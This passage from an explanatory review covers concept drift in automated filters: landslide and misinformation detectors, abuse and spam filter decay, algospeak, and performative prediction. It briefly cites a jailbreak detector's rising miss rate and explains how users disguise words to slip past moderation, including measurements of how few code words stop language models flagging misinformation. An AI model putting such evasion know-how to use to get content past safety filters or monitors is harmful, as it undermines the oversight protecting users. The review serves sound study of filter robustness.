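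Matching posts to records produces only positive labels. A post with no recorded landslide nearby may still be about a real one, since newspapers often miss small landslides in rural areas. ASSED therefore takes its negative examples from posts that its own filters have rejected. EventMapper does this with posts that contain stop words, and deletes the stop word before training because the classifier could otherwise just learn the stop list.

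EventMapper also updates its stop list automatically. It periodically uses the five most frequent terms in posts its classifiers have judged irrelevant as the new stop words. Filtering on these words removed 10% to 20% of the irrelevant posts before they reached a classifier. But the classifiers' earlier decisions then affect which negative examples later classifiers are trained on. If the classifiers wrongly rejected many posts about a real landslide, a word from those posts could enter the stop list, and the next classifiers would be trained to repeat the mistake. The corroborating sources protect only the positive examples from this kind of error.

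### Keeping the old classifiers

At the end of each month, ASSED trains new classifiers on that month's labelled posts. It also updates copies of the existing classifiers with the new labels and keeps the originals. If margin density, the share of posts a classifier labels with low confidence, rises, ASSED can create a new classifier before the month ends.

The program stores each classifier with its training data. For new posts, it can use the most recent classifiers or those trained on the most similar posts. To measure similarity, it turns each post into a vector of 300 numbers. Suprem and colleagues, who describe the same detector in a companion paper, store only the average vector of each training set, which makes the search faster. Choosing an old classifier by similarity takes no new labels and suits drift that recurs, such as in election seasons.

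Several classifiers then vote on each post. In one version, the weight of a classifier's vote is its earlier accuracy divided by the sum for all the classifiers:

w_i = f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

Here f is the F-score, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F-score of 0.72. If two classifiers have F-scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their votes get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

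### How much did retraining help?

In December 2018, the retrained classifiers had an F-score of 0.988, while the better of two sets trained only on 2014 data scored 0.762. Suprem and Pu also ran the original LITMUS on the 2018 posts and counted the landslides that each system found. In the table, the monthly scores come from *Event Detection in Noisy Streaming Data*, the event counts from the ASSED paper, and the sizes of the labelled sets from its companion.

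| 2018 | Posts in labelled set | Score, 2014 classifiers | Score, retrained | Landslides, original LITMUS | Landslides, ASSED | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 378 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 480 | 878 | 1.8 |
| August | 212 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 644 | 1,325 | 2.1 |
| September | 386 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 365 | 878 | 2.4 |
| October | 498 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 501 | 1,147 | 2.3 |
| November | 1,770 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 508 | 1,280 | 2.5 |
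| December | 446 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 149 | 519 | 3.5 |

December was the best month for both sets of classifiers. Over the six months, the retrained classifiers averaged 0.90 and the old ones 0.61. ASSED was therefore usually less accurate than it was in December, though retraining usually helped slightly more than it did that month.

The old classifiers' score fell to 0.38 in November but was back at 0.75 a month later, so they didn't get steadily worse. Election posts would explain this pattern, since the United States held elections that November, but the papers don't test the explanation. If it is right, much of the loss in score came from recurring drift.

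Both landslide papers report that the new system, ASSED, detects "almost 350% more" landslides than the original, LITMUS. The figure comes from December, when ASSED found 519 landslides and LITMUS found 149. That is 3.5 times as many, or 248% more. In July the ratio was only 1.8. Over all six months, ASSED found 6,027 landslides and LITMUS found 2,647, a ratio of about 2.3. ASSED also rejected 211 false detections that LITMUS had made.

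The extra landslides can't be attributed to retraining alone, because ASSED was also better at finding place names and used a newer method of turning text into numbers, which held up better as language changed. It's uncertain how many of the extra detections were real. According to the *EventMapper* paper, reputable sources confirmed only about 5% of the events that the group detected on social media, and the only evidence for the rest was the classifiers' output.

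The F-scores come from small sets of posts, but that isn't their main weakness, because random variation is too small to explain the gap of 0.33 between the two scores. The July set had 378 posts, half of which appear to have matched a recorded event. The smallest set, from August, had 106 matched posts, and with that many, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The more serious problem is that the same matching procedure labelled both the training and test posts. A high F-score shows that the classifiers could reproduce the labels of the few posts near a recorded event. It is much weaker evidence of how well they classify posts about landslides that no newspaper covered, where a social sensor is most useful. The negative examples were posts that earlier filters had already rejected, so they may have been easier than average to classify. The retrained classifiers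 might also have learned the names of places in the news that month, which would help them on test posts about the same events but not help them recognize a new landslide.

A random sample of posts labelled by people would have avoided most of these problems. Still, the retrained classifiers did much better in all six months, so retraining probably helped, even if 0.988 is too high. Both papers compare the complete adaptive system with classifiers that never changed, so they don't show which part of the system helped most, or how much, if anything, the extra trigger based on margin density added.

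### Three conditions that landslides met

ASSED ran on 2018 data without anyone labelling new posts by hand. Three conditions made this possible, and they have little to do with the choice of drift detector.

The positive labels came from records that the posters did not control, such as rainfall measurements and earthquake magnitudes. The records had gaps, and some, such as the Geological Survey's landslide reports, disappeared. When Suprem and Pu added floods to the system, they found that 3,427 of 9,298 river gauges in the United States were out of order or out of date. But gauges don't break because people change their words, so ASSED could switch sources and keep labelling. A corroborating source for the invented insult "thimble" would have to record what people meant by the word, independently of their posts.

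The entry keywords also stayed valid. In 2018 people still used "landslide" for the physical event, and the drift was in the word's other uses. Suprem and Pu deliberately kept the keywords general, because narrower ones would miss relevant posts and might need changing as language drifted. If people had switched to a new word, their posts would never have reached the classifiers, so margin density would not have risen and the monthly retraining would have continued without any examples of the new word.

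ASSED also relied heavily on the keywords to label posts. A post from a town with a recorded landslide is probably about the landslide only if it also contains a word like "mudslide". Without that requirement, the program would have given a positive label to every post about the town that week, including restaurant reviews. A platform's abuse filter can read all posts, so it doesn't need keywords to collect them, but to use ASSED's labelling method it would still need a way to identify which posts a record applies to.

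People who posted about landslides had no reason to hide from the detector, and neither did people who posted about the Fleetwood Mac song "Landslide". The drift was therefore intrinsic. *Event Detection in Noisy Streaming Data* states that the system updates itself against "adversarial drift", but the adversarial conditions it lists are noise, unpredictable changes, limited feedback and a small number of posts per event. None of these involves people changing their words to avoid detection.

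### From wildfires to COVID-19 misinformation

EventMapper extended the approach to wildfires and floods. For wildfires, it collected posts containing "wildfire" or "brushfire" and took its records from NASA satellites that detect fires. For floods, it used "flood" and "heavy rain", with river gauges and news articles as the records. These words also have other uses, such as "flood" in political posts about immigrants. More than 60% of the posts collected by keyword were irrelevant to the disaster, even after a fixed stop list had removed some. The paper gives no accuracy figures for either new detector. Wildfires and floods also meet the three conditions, so even good figures would not have shown whether the method works without them.

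The group later worked on a harder problem, detecting false news about COVID-19. In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) trained classifiers on nine collections of true and false texts and tested each classifier on all nine. One trained on the CoAID collection had an F-score of 0.97 on unseen texts from that collection, but between 0.47 and 0.79 on the other eight. The collections included tweets, headlines and full articles, so drift over time explains only part of the drop.

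Suprem and Pu's remedy was to reject some of a classifier's predictions. Their program groups the training texts into clusters and rejects a prediction if the new text is too far from its nearest cluster, or if the prediction disagrees with that cluster's label. This raised F-scores on unfamiliar collections by about 0.1 to 0.2, and people could then label the rejected texts. In the same year, they also developed *MiDAS* (2022), which chooses the best-fitting classifier from a stored set for each group of new texts. It is a more elaborate version of ASSED's reuse by similarity, and it improved accuracy by more than 10% over methods that combine several unreliable labels.

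Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, then tracked the false news by collecting tweets about COVID-19 for 25 months, starting in January 2020. This time, fixed keywords were not enough. The researchers added words such as "omicron", "ivermectin" and "plandemic" to their list, and searched the older tweets again after each update. Some people wrote about quarantine without using the word, and others could replace letters with look-alike characters to fool keyword filters.

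To find such posts, the researchers trained a language model on the tweets that the keywords had caught, but hid the keywords so that the model had to rely on the surrounding text. They then added tweets that the model placed close to its training tweets, which made the collection about 25% larger.

The labels were also less dependable than those for landslides, because no instrument measures whether a claim about a vaccine is true. Most labels came from classifiers trained on older collections of false news, which were also at risk of going out of date. As a check, five people labeled each post in a sample. The researchers kept 400 posts a month on which all five agreed, which left out the most disputed cases.

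Classifiers trained on the first three months lost accuracy over the following months, and most text-only classifiers ended up close to random guessing. Suprem and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on the previous period's labels. Those updated monthly again approached random guessing after a few rounds, while those updated every two months lost less accuracy. The researchers attribute the losses after retraining to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what a model learned from earlier ones.

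Monthly retraining had worked for landslides, so the schedule alone can't explain the failure in the COVID-19 experiment. ASSED kept its old classifiers alongside the updated copies, which limits the damage from forgetting, and its positive labels came from outside records. The COVID-19 experiment changed both of these, as well as the type of classifier and the subject, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to worse labels. But it does show that frequent retraining can fail even with a steady supply of new labels.

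In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended the free access that had let university groups collect tweets in bulk. Anyone building a new version of LITMUS would have to pay for posts or get them from another platform. A platform that runs its own abuse filter is less affected, because it already has the posts.

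## How quickly do abuse and misuse filters lose accuracy?

The rate varies between datasets. On one collection of English tweets, an abuse filter missed 60% of the abuse in the newest tweets, compared with 16% when researchers mixed old and new tweets before training. On Chinese posts spanning eight years, a similar filter lost almost no accuracy. Researchers have published fewer measurements for misuse filters, but one detector of jailbreaks (prompts written to make an AI model ignore its safety training) missed 0.2% of them at first and 5.5% nine months later.

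The usual way of testing a classifier does not show how much accuracy it loses over time. Researchers shuffle a collection of posts, train on most of it and test on the rest, so the filter learns from posts written in the same weeks as the test posts. A filter in use can learn only from posts written before the ones it has to classify. Most of the studies below split their collections by date, which comes closer to that situation.

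### Six months of Italian tweets

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) identifies only one earlier study that measured how abuse filters decay, by Florio and colleagues (2020). The team trained two classifiers on roughly 11,000 tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma from 2015 to 2017, then tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. One classifier was a support vector machine, and the other was AlBERTo, an Italian version of the language model BERT. Over the six months, AlBERTo's F-score for hate speech fell from 0.557 to 0.330, and the support vector machine's fell from 0.540 to 0.256.

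Those figures may partly reflect a change in how common hateful tweets were. Annotators labelled 32.5% of the September tweets as hateful and only 8.6% of the February ones. When hate gets rarer, a filter's precision falls even if its error rates stay the same, and its F-score falls with it.

This effect is large enough to account for the whole drop. In September, AlBERTo caught 53.5% of the hateful tweets and, as its precision implies, wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. If those two rates had stayed the same and only the share of hate had changed to February's, its F-score would have been 0.32, slightly below the measured 0.33. The same calculation for the support vector machine gives 0.25, against a measured 0.256.

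By February, AlBERTo caught 71% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 24% of the others, both higher rates than before. The extra false flags are a problem for a platform, but the model had not become worse at recognizing new abuse.

Florio and colleagues also trained a version of AlBERTo on all the earlier monthly samples, without the 2015–2017 tweets. In February this version scored 0.43. It wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless tweets but caught only 54% of the hateful ones. Newer training data made the filter more precise but also made it miss more hateful tweets.

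### German comments before and during the pandemic

Justen and colleagues used 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had read each one before publication and rejected about 6.6%. The researchers trained two classifiers on the frequencies of 3,000 common words and word pairs, one using comments from before the last eight months and the other using an equally large sample from the whole period. They tested both on other comments from the last eight months.

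| Month tested | F-score, trained on earlier comments | F-score, trained on the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The older classifier lost 0.18 in seven months, but the one with newer training data lost 0.12, so much of the older one's loss had little to do with outdated training. A changing mix of accepted and rejected comments may again explain part of it, because the researchers balanced the two over the whole dataset but apparently not within each month. The gap between the two classifiers is a better measure of the effect of outdated training. It probably understates that effect, because only a third of the newer training set came from the last eight months.

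The gap widened abruptly in March 2020. "Corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. A classifier that counts words cannot learn anything about a word missing from its training data.

In a further test, Justen and colleagues cut the data into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. The classifiers' scores fell by up to 0.31 on later periods but little or not at all on earlier ones. They suggest this is because commenters keep mentioning old news stories but can't mention ones that haven't happened yet. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same asymmetry in general web text. They trained a small language model on each year's text, and the models were worse at predicting text from later years than from earlier ones.

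### Five collections in four languages

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) sorted abusive and harmless posts separately by date, then trained on the first 70% of each and tested on the last 15%. This kept the share of abuse the same in training and testing. For comparison, they also split each collection at random.

The table shows how much worse the filters did with the split by date. The main model was BERT or a later variant, RoBERTa, and the simple model counted words. A minus sign means the filter did better on the newest posts.

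| Collection | Time span | F-score loss, main model | F-score loss, simple model | Abuse missed by main model, random split | Abuse missed, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.129 | 0.160 | 16% | 60% |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 0.097 | 0.037 | 50% | 69% |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.008 | −0.012 | 45% | 58% |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.007 | 0.045 | 36% | 25% |
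| English, general abuse | 10 days | 0.007 | −0.013 | 16% | 23% |

In the Spanish row, the filter missed 13 percentage points more of the hate speech but also made fewer wrongful flags, so its F-score barely changed. A platform that tracked only the F-score would have overlooked the increase in missed abuse.

Jin and colleagues conclude that longer time spans bring larger losses, but the Chinese collection is an exception. Its search terms were general, such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and people discussed those topics throughout the eight years. The search terms for the English collection on sexism and racism included the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. Most of the abusive tweets in the newest part of that collection were about the show's contestants, who hardly appeared in the older part. A filter's measured loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily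 on how the posts were collected.

Language could matter too, but each non-English collection also differs from the others in topic and search terms. Five collections are too few to separate these influences.

### Do larger and newer models hold up better?

In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the more complex models had no consistent advantage over time. BERT lost less than the simple model on the Chinese posts but more on the Italian ones, where the simple model also scored higher on the newest tweets. Training on related data helped somewhat. On the English tweets about sexism and racism, ordinary RoBERTa lost 0.169, while a version already trained on 11 hate and toxicity datasets lost 0.129.

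OpenAssistant, a general-purpose language model with 30 billion parameters, received only a short instruction and no training on the collection. It scored 0.71 on the newest of those tweets, ahead of ordinary RoBERTa at 0.66. It scored lower on the random sample, at 0.64, perhaps because the newest tweets contained more swearing. So the newest tweets were harder for filters trained on the older ones, but not harder in general.

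Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, looked for a general rule using portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, but no abuse data. Models that relied on narrow, highly informative features were the most accurate on data from the training period but lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Models that used general features learned from other data started out less accurate and declined more gradually. The cooking show fits this pattern because a contestant's name is very informative for one season.

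The most recent measurements on abuse come from *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the highest average score, but its F-score on hateful posts fell from 0.762 to 0.603. The paper attributes such declines to models relying on older word associations, and gives the example of mT0-large, an open model whose score fell from 0.505 to 0.381.

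The changing share of hateful posts again explains much of this better. One model, FLAN-T5-small, seems to have labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. Those shares and the published scores together give the models' error rates. mT0-large caught about 49% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of harmless ones in both years, so it hadn't declined. GPT-4o caught about 81% in both years, while its false positive rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%.

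GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so outdated training data can't explain even that small rise. Larger models usually scored higher, but their scores didn't fall less. The F-score on hateful posts fell by 0.16 for the base version of FLAN-T5, 0.22 for the large version and 0.19 for the extra-large one.

Newer measurements on tasks other than abuse detection show that accuracy can rise or fall over time. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles and on predicting citations between scientific papers. As the material became more recent, both versions got better at the news questions and worse at predicting citations. In a wider test of 19 open models on 12 tasks, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. A platform should therefore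 use a recent labelled sample to measure its filter's current accuracy.

Regular retraining also helped on questions posted to Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports that a classifier trained once gradually got worse over 52 weeks, while one retrained every quarter stayed much steadier.

### New words, new topics or new labels?

The right fix depends on why the filter lost accuracy. If only the vocabulary has changed, adding a list of new terms might be enough. A new topic requires new examples, and if moderators have changed their standards, the old labels are wrong as well. None of these studies fully separates these three causes.

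Jin and colleagues came closest, by deleting words related to particular topics from the English tweets about sexism and racism. This cut the loss from 0.129 to 0.097, but only because the filter's score fell more on the random split than on the newest tweets, where it fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.721. Deleting a smaller set of words, mostly names and hashtags from the cooking show, raised the score on the newest tweets by just 0.003.

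Deleting a contestant's name doesn't remove the topic, which also affected the labels. The annotators knew the show and had labelled some expressions of dislike for female contestants as sexist, even when the tweet didn't mention women. The filter was more likely to classify these tweets correctly when they also contained a word like "girls". New names, a new topic and the annotators' knowledge of the show all contributed to the same errors.

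In a separate experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary alone, using 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. One sentence in each pair used a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", in place of an older word. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of pairs, and Google's Perspective did so in 2.9%. New words alone can therefore change a filter's decisions. But most of these coinages weren't insults, so the experiment is weak evidence about coded terms.

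Words that gain a hateful meaning while keeping a harmless one are harder to test. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 such English words, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "curry" and "karen". The researchers began with 21,263 entries from existing lists of abusive words and kept those with both an offensive and a neutral dictionary definition. They then had language models judge each remaining word twice, as an early 20th-century linguist and as a modern one, and checked the words on which the two judgements differed. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words, so the list gives examples but doesn't measure how common such changes are.

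All 19 words kept their harmless sense, so a blocklist containing them would flag recipes and weather reports. None had lost a hateful sense. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their older sources, American newspapers that rarely printed slurs. Words can lose a hateful sense, as when the people a slur targets reclaim it. The list also can't show how fast meanings change, because the newspapers end in 1964 and the modern posts begin in 2001.

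Changes in labelling have received the least attention. Florio and colleagues suspected that part of the fall in hateful tweets came from their annotators, whose guidelines used examples from earlier years. Justen and colleagues point out that a newspaper's management can decide to change what it rejects, but they didn't check whether this had happened at the newspaper they studied. A simple, direct test would be to have the same people label a shuffled sample of old and new posts, without dates, and compare the results with the original labels.

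### When spammers change more than their words

Filters can also fail because the features they measure stop being useful. For *Hunting for Spammers*, El-Mawass and Alaboodi (2015) collected tweets from popular hashtags in Saudi Arabia in late 2014. In a hand-labelled sample from one football hashtag, about three quarters of the tweets were spam.

Earlier spam filters relied on an account's age and its numbers of followers and friends, but none of these were among the most useful features in the new study. Spammers could buy followers, follow each other, and leave new accounts idle until they were old enough to look normal. Many also posted harmless automated tweets between the advertisements, or added random letters so that repeated messages weren't identical. Links were little help because about 80% of the spam tweets had none, and when the researchers checked 5,000 spam tweets with links,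 Google's Safe Browsing service flagged no links as malicious. In *Twitter Spam Detection*, a review of 55 papers, Bazzaz Abkenar, Haghi Kashani and colleagues (2020) also note that blacklists lag behind because spammers keep changing their strategies.

El-Mawass and Alaboodi responded by designing features that are harder to fake. Suppose an account uses one hashtag 147 times and 20 others once each. A count of different hashtags gives 21, which looks like normal variety. Their diversity index, 1 divided by the sum of each hashtag's squared share of the total, gives 1.29, which shows that the account is promoting one thing.

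They also retrained classifiers on the new data using the features from three earlier spam filters. Two of these feature sets did clearly worse than the new one, while the third nearly matched it. Retraining on new labels can't help much if the filter uses the wrong features. But the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the original filters had lost, because the data behind two of them weren't available. Earlier research had also mostly studied spam in English and Chinese, so some of the difference may come from studying different groups of spammers rather than from change over time.

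### Missing posts and unknown causes

Most of these collections contain only posts that were still online when researchers gathered them. Jin and colleagues had to download the Italian tweets again using their ID numbers, and ended up with 3,962 of the original 6,928 after removing duplicates. They couldn't retrieve tweets that Twitter or the users had deleted. If a platform removes the most blatant abuse, researchers can collect only the abuse that its moderators missed or tolerated. Older posts have also had more time to disappear, so the old and new parts of a collection may differ even if people's writing hasn't changed. The German comments are an exception because they include the ones that moderators rejected.

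The drift with the clearest explanations came from the pandemic and the cooking show. It was intrinsic, so newer training data should help with it. The Saudi spammers' tactics look adversarial, but El-Mawass and Alaboodi inferred this from the tactics themselves. None of the studies compares when new wording appeared with when a platform changed its filter.

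## Do users change their words because of the filter?

In 2012 Instagram restricted 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders. It removed some from search results and showed warnings with links to help services for others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examines how users reacted, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users largely stopped using the tags that no longer worked in search and switched to altered spellings. The restricted tags had an average of about 40 altered versions each, and one had 107.

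Most of the new tags were easy to recognize. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, a summary of the study, quotes four of them. Two differ from the original by one letter, the third by three letter insertions, deletions or replacements, and the fourth by seven, mostly because it is an abbreviation. The altered tags became more complex over time. People may have been avoiding spellings they expected Instagram to restrict next, or the simple misspellings may have occurred to them first.

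Posts with the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts with the original tags, and received 15% to 30% more likes and comments. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggests that the ban made more material easy to find, because a search that used to return one tag now returned dozens of similar ones.

The evidence that the restrictions caused the new spellings is fairly strong. Users abandoned the tags that Instagram had removed from search and adopted similar spellings that could still be searched. Any popular tag collects some misspellings, though, so a useful check would be to count them for equally popular tags that Instagram did not restrict.

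The evidence about engagement is weaker. The people who switched to the altered tags may have been the community's most committed members, who would have attracted more likes and comments anyway. Instagram was also growing quickly in those years. Comparing two sets of posts can't establish the claim in the summary's full headline that banning words "makes it worse".

Instagram's restriction was also easier to work around than most filters because it was a fixed list, and anyone could test a tag by searching for it. A classifier that scores whole posts gives users much less information about which words affect the score.

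### Guessing what the filter punishes

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed TikTok creators about algospeak, the practice of altering or replacing words because of automatic moderation. The creators said they used it to avoid unfair penalties and shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people. They often had to guess what would be penalized, and many were writing about harmless subjects that they believed TikTok disapproved of. One example is a disguised spelling of "lesbian". *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) likewise describes creators who change or invent words to get around restrictions they consider unjust.

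Unlike counts of Instagram tags, these interviews give direct evidence of why creators change their words, but they don't show whether the creators were right about the filter. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (2026) examines captions on Chinese social media videos and attributes the altered words partly to users' distrust of the platform. Videos with embedded advertisements had fewer altered words overall, but more on a few topics that the platform had explicitly warned about. Creators with money at stake seem to have reserved altered words for topics where they knew of a rule.

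A filter can change how people write about a subject even if it has never flagged that subject. This complicates the earlier definition of adversarial drift, in which only the harmful items change. Suppose 200 posts a day contain a disguised word, and 150 of them are harmless posts by people who fear the filter. If the next version of the filter learns to treat the disguise as a sign of abuse, it will wrongly flag those 150 posts. Those people will then have good reason to distrust the filter and may disguise more words.

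### A disguise that readers can still understand

People can't change their words without limit, because their readers have to understand them. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this limit with two curves. Let d be the amount of disguise in a message, U(d) the share of the audience that understands it, and D(d) the probability that a filter flags it. Both fall as d increases. They model the first as

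U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

where β is the point at which half the audience is lost and α sets how steeply understanding falls. Someone who wants to reach many readers will choose the d that maximizes

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

The best choice depends heavily on what the audience already knows. Suppose the filter's curve has the same shape, with α = 2 and a halfway point at d = 2. For an audience of strangers with β = 1, the best possible value is about 0.07, at d = 1.5. For insiders with β = 4, it is about 0.78, at d = 3. A group with its own vocabulary can therefore evade the same filter far more successfully than someone addressing the general public.

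To measure the curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised them in seven ways at five levels, which gave 700 items. They first disguised the words that had most influenced a language model to classify a statement as false. They then tested how well seven language models could classify each item as misinformation or not, and how well they could restore the original words. The second task was a stand-in for understanding.

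As more words in a statement were replaced with code words, the models lost its meaning before they stopped flagging it. GPT-4o-mini failed to restore half the statements after an estimated 0.85 replacements, so a single code word was usually enough to prevent it from restoring a statement. It failed to flag half the statements after about 2.7 replacements, or 3.7 according to the paper's appendix. Across all seven models, it took between 0.5 and 1.2 replacements before they failed to restore half the statements, and between 1.7 and 3.7 before they failed to flag half.

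Other disguises gave different results. Simple spelling changes left most words recoverable, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of those statements at the highest level. With another disguise, three of the seven models missed half the statements after three or four changes, though they could still restore most of the words. Recovering a message's meaning and recognizing that it breaks a rule are therefore partly separate abilities.

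The experiment doesn't show at what point human readers would stop understanding. The models had no earlier conversation to draw on, whereas members of a forum may have seen a code word explained or used many times. The figure of 0.85 is best read as a rough estimate for a stranger who sees a code word for the first time.

Still, the limit helps explain why so many of the Instagram tags differed from the originals by only a letter or two. Newcomers had to be able to find and recognize them. A group that replaces "thimble", the invented insult from earlier, with an unrelated word has to teach its readers the replacement, and if it does so in public, moderators can learn it too. The group loses some of its audience with each change of word, at least for a while. A small private group loses much less of its audience, because its members can agree on a new word in one message.

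### When the data depend on the model

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a distribution D that the classifier doesn't affect. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework for performative prediction, the distribution depends on θ, the settings of the deployed model, and is written D(θ). For a filter, θ includes the weight it gives each word and the threshold for flagging a post. Changing θ changes what people write, and therefore changes D(θ). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, points out that the change can be in P(X) or in P(Y | X).

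Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or cost, when a filter with settings θ handles a labelled post z. The performative risk is the average loss on the posts that people write while that filter is running:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A platform can't calculate this from old posts, because people wrote those under a different filter. What it usually does is retrain on the latest posts, deploy the result, and repeat. If θ_t is the filter in week t, the next one is

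θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining on that data gives the platform the same filter back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all possible models, taking into account how people would react to each one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have a much higher risk than an optimal one.

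Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss changes smoothly and has a single clear minimum, and if people do not react too strongly to the model. Specifically, retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can move when θ moves by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β (unrelated to the β above) limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change.

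People who evade a filter can easily break this condition. A small change in θ can raise a word's score from just below the filter's threshold to just above it, and everyone who uses that word to insult people may then switch to another one.

### Two words and a weekly update

Suppose a group writes 100 abusive posts a week, each with one of two coded insults, "thimble" or "bobbin". Each week, 40 harmless posts also contain "thimble" and 40 others contain "bobbin". At the end of each week, the platform labels all these posts and retrains its filter. The new filter blocks a word if more than half of that week's posts with the word were abusive. At first the filter blocks nothing, and the whole group uses "thimble".

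What happens next depends on how many people switch words when the filter blocks only one of them. The table compares a group where everyone switches with one where half do. If the filter blocks both words, a group divides its posts equally between the two words.

| Week | Everyone switches: words blocked | Abuse missed | Harmless posts blocked | Half switch: words blocked | Abuse missed | Harmless posts blocked |
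|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100 | 0 | none | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | thimble | 100 | 40 | thimble | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | bobbin | 100 | 40 | both | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | thimble | 100 | 40 | both | 0 | 80 |

When everyone switches, the retrained filter always blocks last week's word. From the second week on, it makes 140 mistakes a week, compared with 100 if the platform had no filter. A test on the previous week's posts would not reveal the problem, because the new filter would catch all the abuse in them and make only 40 mistakes.

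When only half the group switches, the abusive posts that still use "thimble" keep that word blocked while the filter learns about "bobbin". By the third week it blocks both words and makes 80 mistakes. Retraining then changes nothing, so this filter is stable. It is also optimal if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Blocking both words would also be stable and optimal for the fast-moving group, but retraining on each week's data alone never produces that filter, because each week's abuse uses only one of the words. If the platform instead trains on all the posts so far, then after two weeks each word has appeared in 100 abusive posts and 80 harmless ones, and the filter blocks both from the third week on. A sliding window that drops old posts would be a poor choice here, although it suits many kinds of intrinsic drift.

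Retraining can also settle on the wrong filter. Suppose half the group switches as before, but any blocking provokes the group into writing 130 abusive posts a week instead of 100, and each word now appears in 55 harmless posts. Retraining again ends with both words blocked. Because each word then appears in 65 abusive posts and 55 harmless ones, the filter seems justified. It blocks 110 harmless posts a week and misses no abusive ones, while having no filter would mean missing 100 abusive posts. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the platform would do better without the filter, but it can't learn this from data collected while the filter is running. If missing an abusive post is more than 1.1 times as harmful as blocking a harmless one, keeping the filter is better.

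Miller and colleagues look for the optimal model directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing. They identify conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so a search can't get trapped in a poor local minimum. The platform would still have to learn how users respond to different filters, usually by deploying several and observing the results.

Another approach is to make the classifier less sensitive to people's reactions. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that repeated retraining may be unsustainable because each update can cause new drift. It proposes a classifier that resists this performative drift and can simulate it. This seems more promising for gradual changes in numerical data than for coded terms, since a simulation would have to predict which of thousands of innocent words a group will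 choose next.

If users had only two words to switch between, the platform could eventually block both. Real users have a whole language to choose from, and blocking each extra word catches more harmless posts. So how long a group can keep switching depends largely on how quickly its readers can learn new words.

### Testing for cause with a checkerboard

When a filter loses accuracy, either users are reacting to it or the language would have changed anyway. CheckerBoard detection, which Gower-Winter and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to distinguish these explanations with a controlled experiment. It replaces the classifier's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at regular intervals, and checks whether the data change with it.

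In the invented case, the platform would block every post with "thimble" and allow every post with "bobbin", regardless of content, then swap the two rules after each fixed number of posts. If abuse moved to the permitted word after each swap, the filter's decisions would almost certainly be the cause. A news story or fashion might also make one word more popular, but it wouldn't make the popular word switch each time the rules did.

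The method works on a numerical feature, such as a measurement from −1 to 1. It divides the range into groups and predicts class 1 and class 0 in alternating groups. After a set number of items, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions. For each trial, it compares the first and last items to see how the density of each class has changed where the predictions were right and where they were wrong. A Mann-Whitney U test then checks whether those two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

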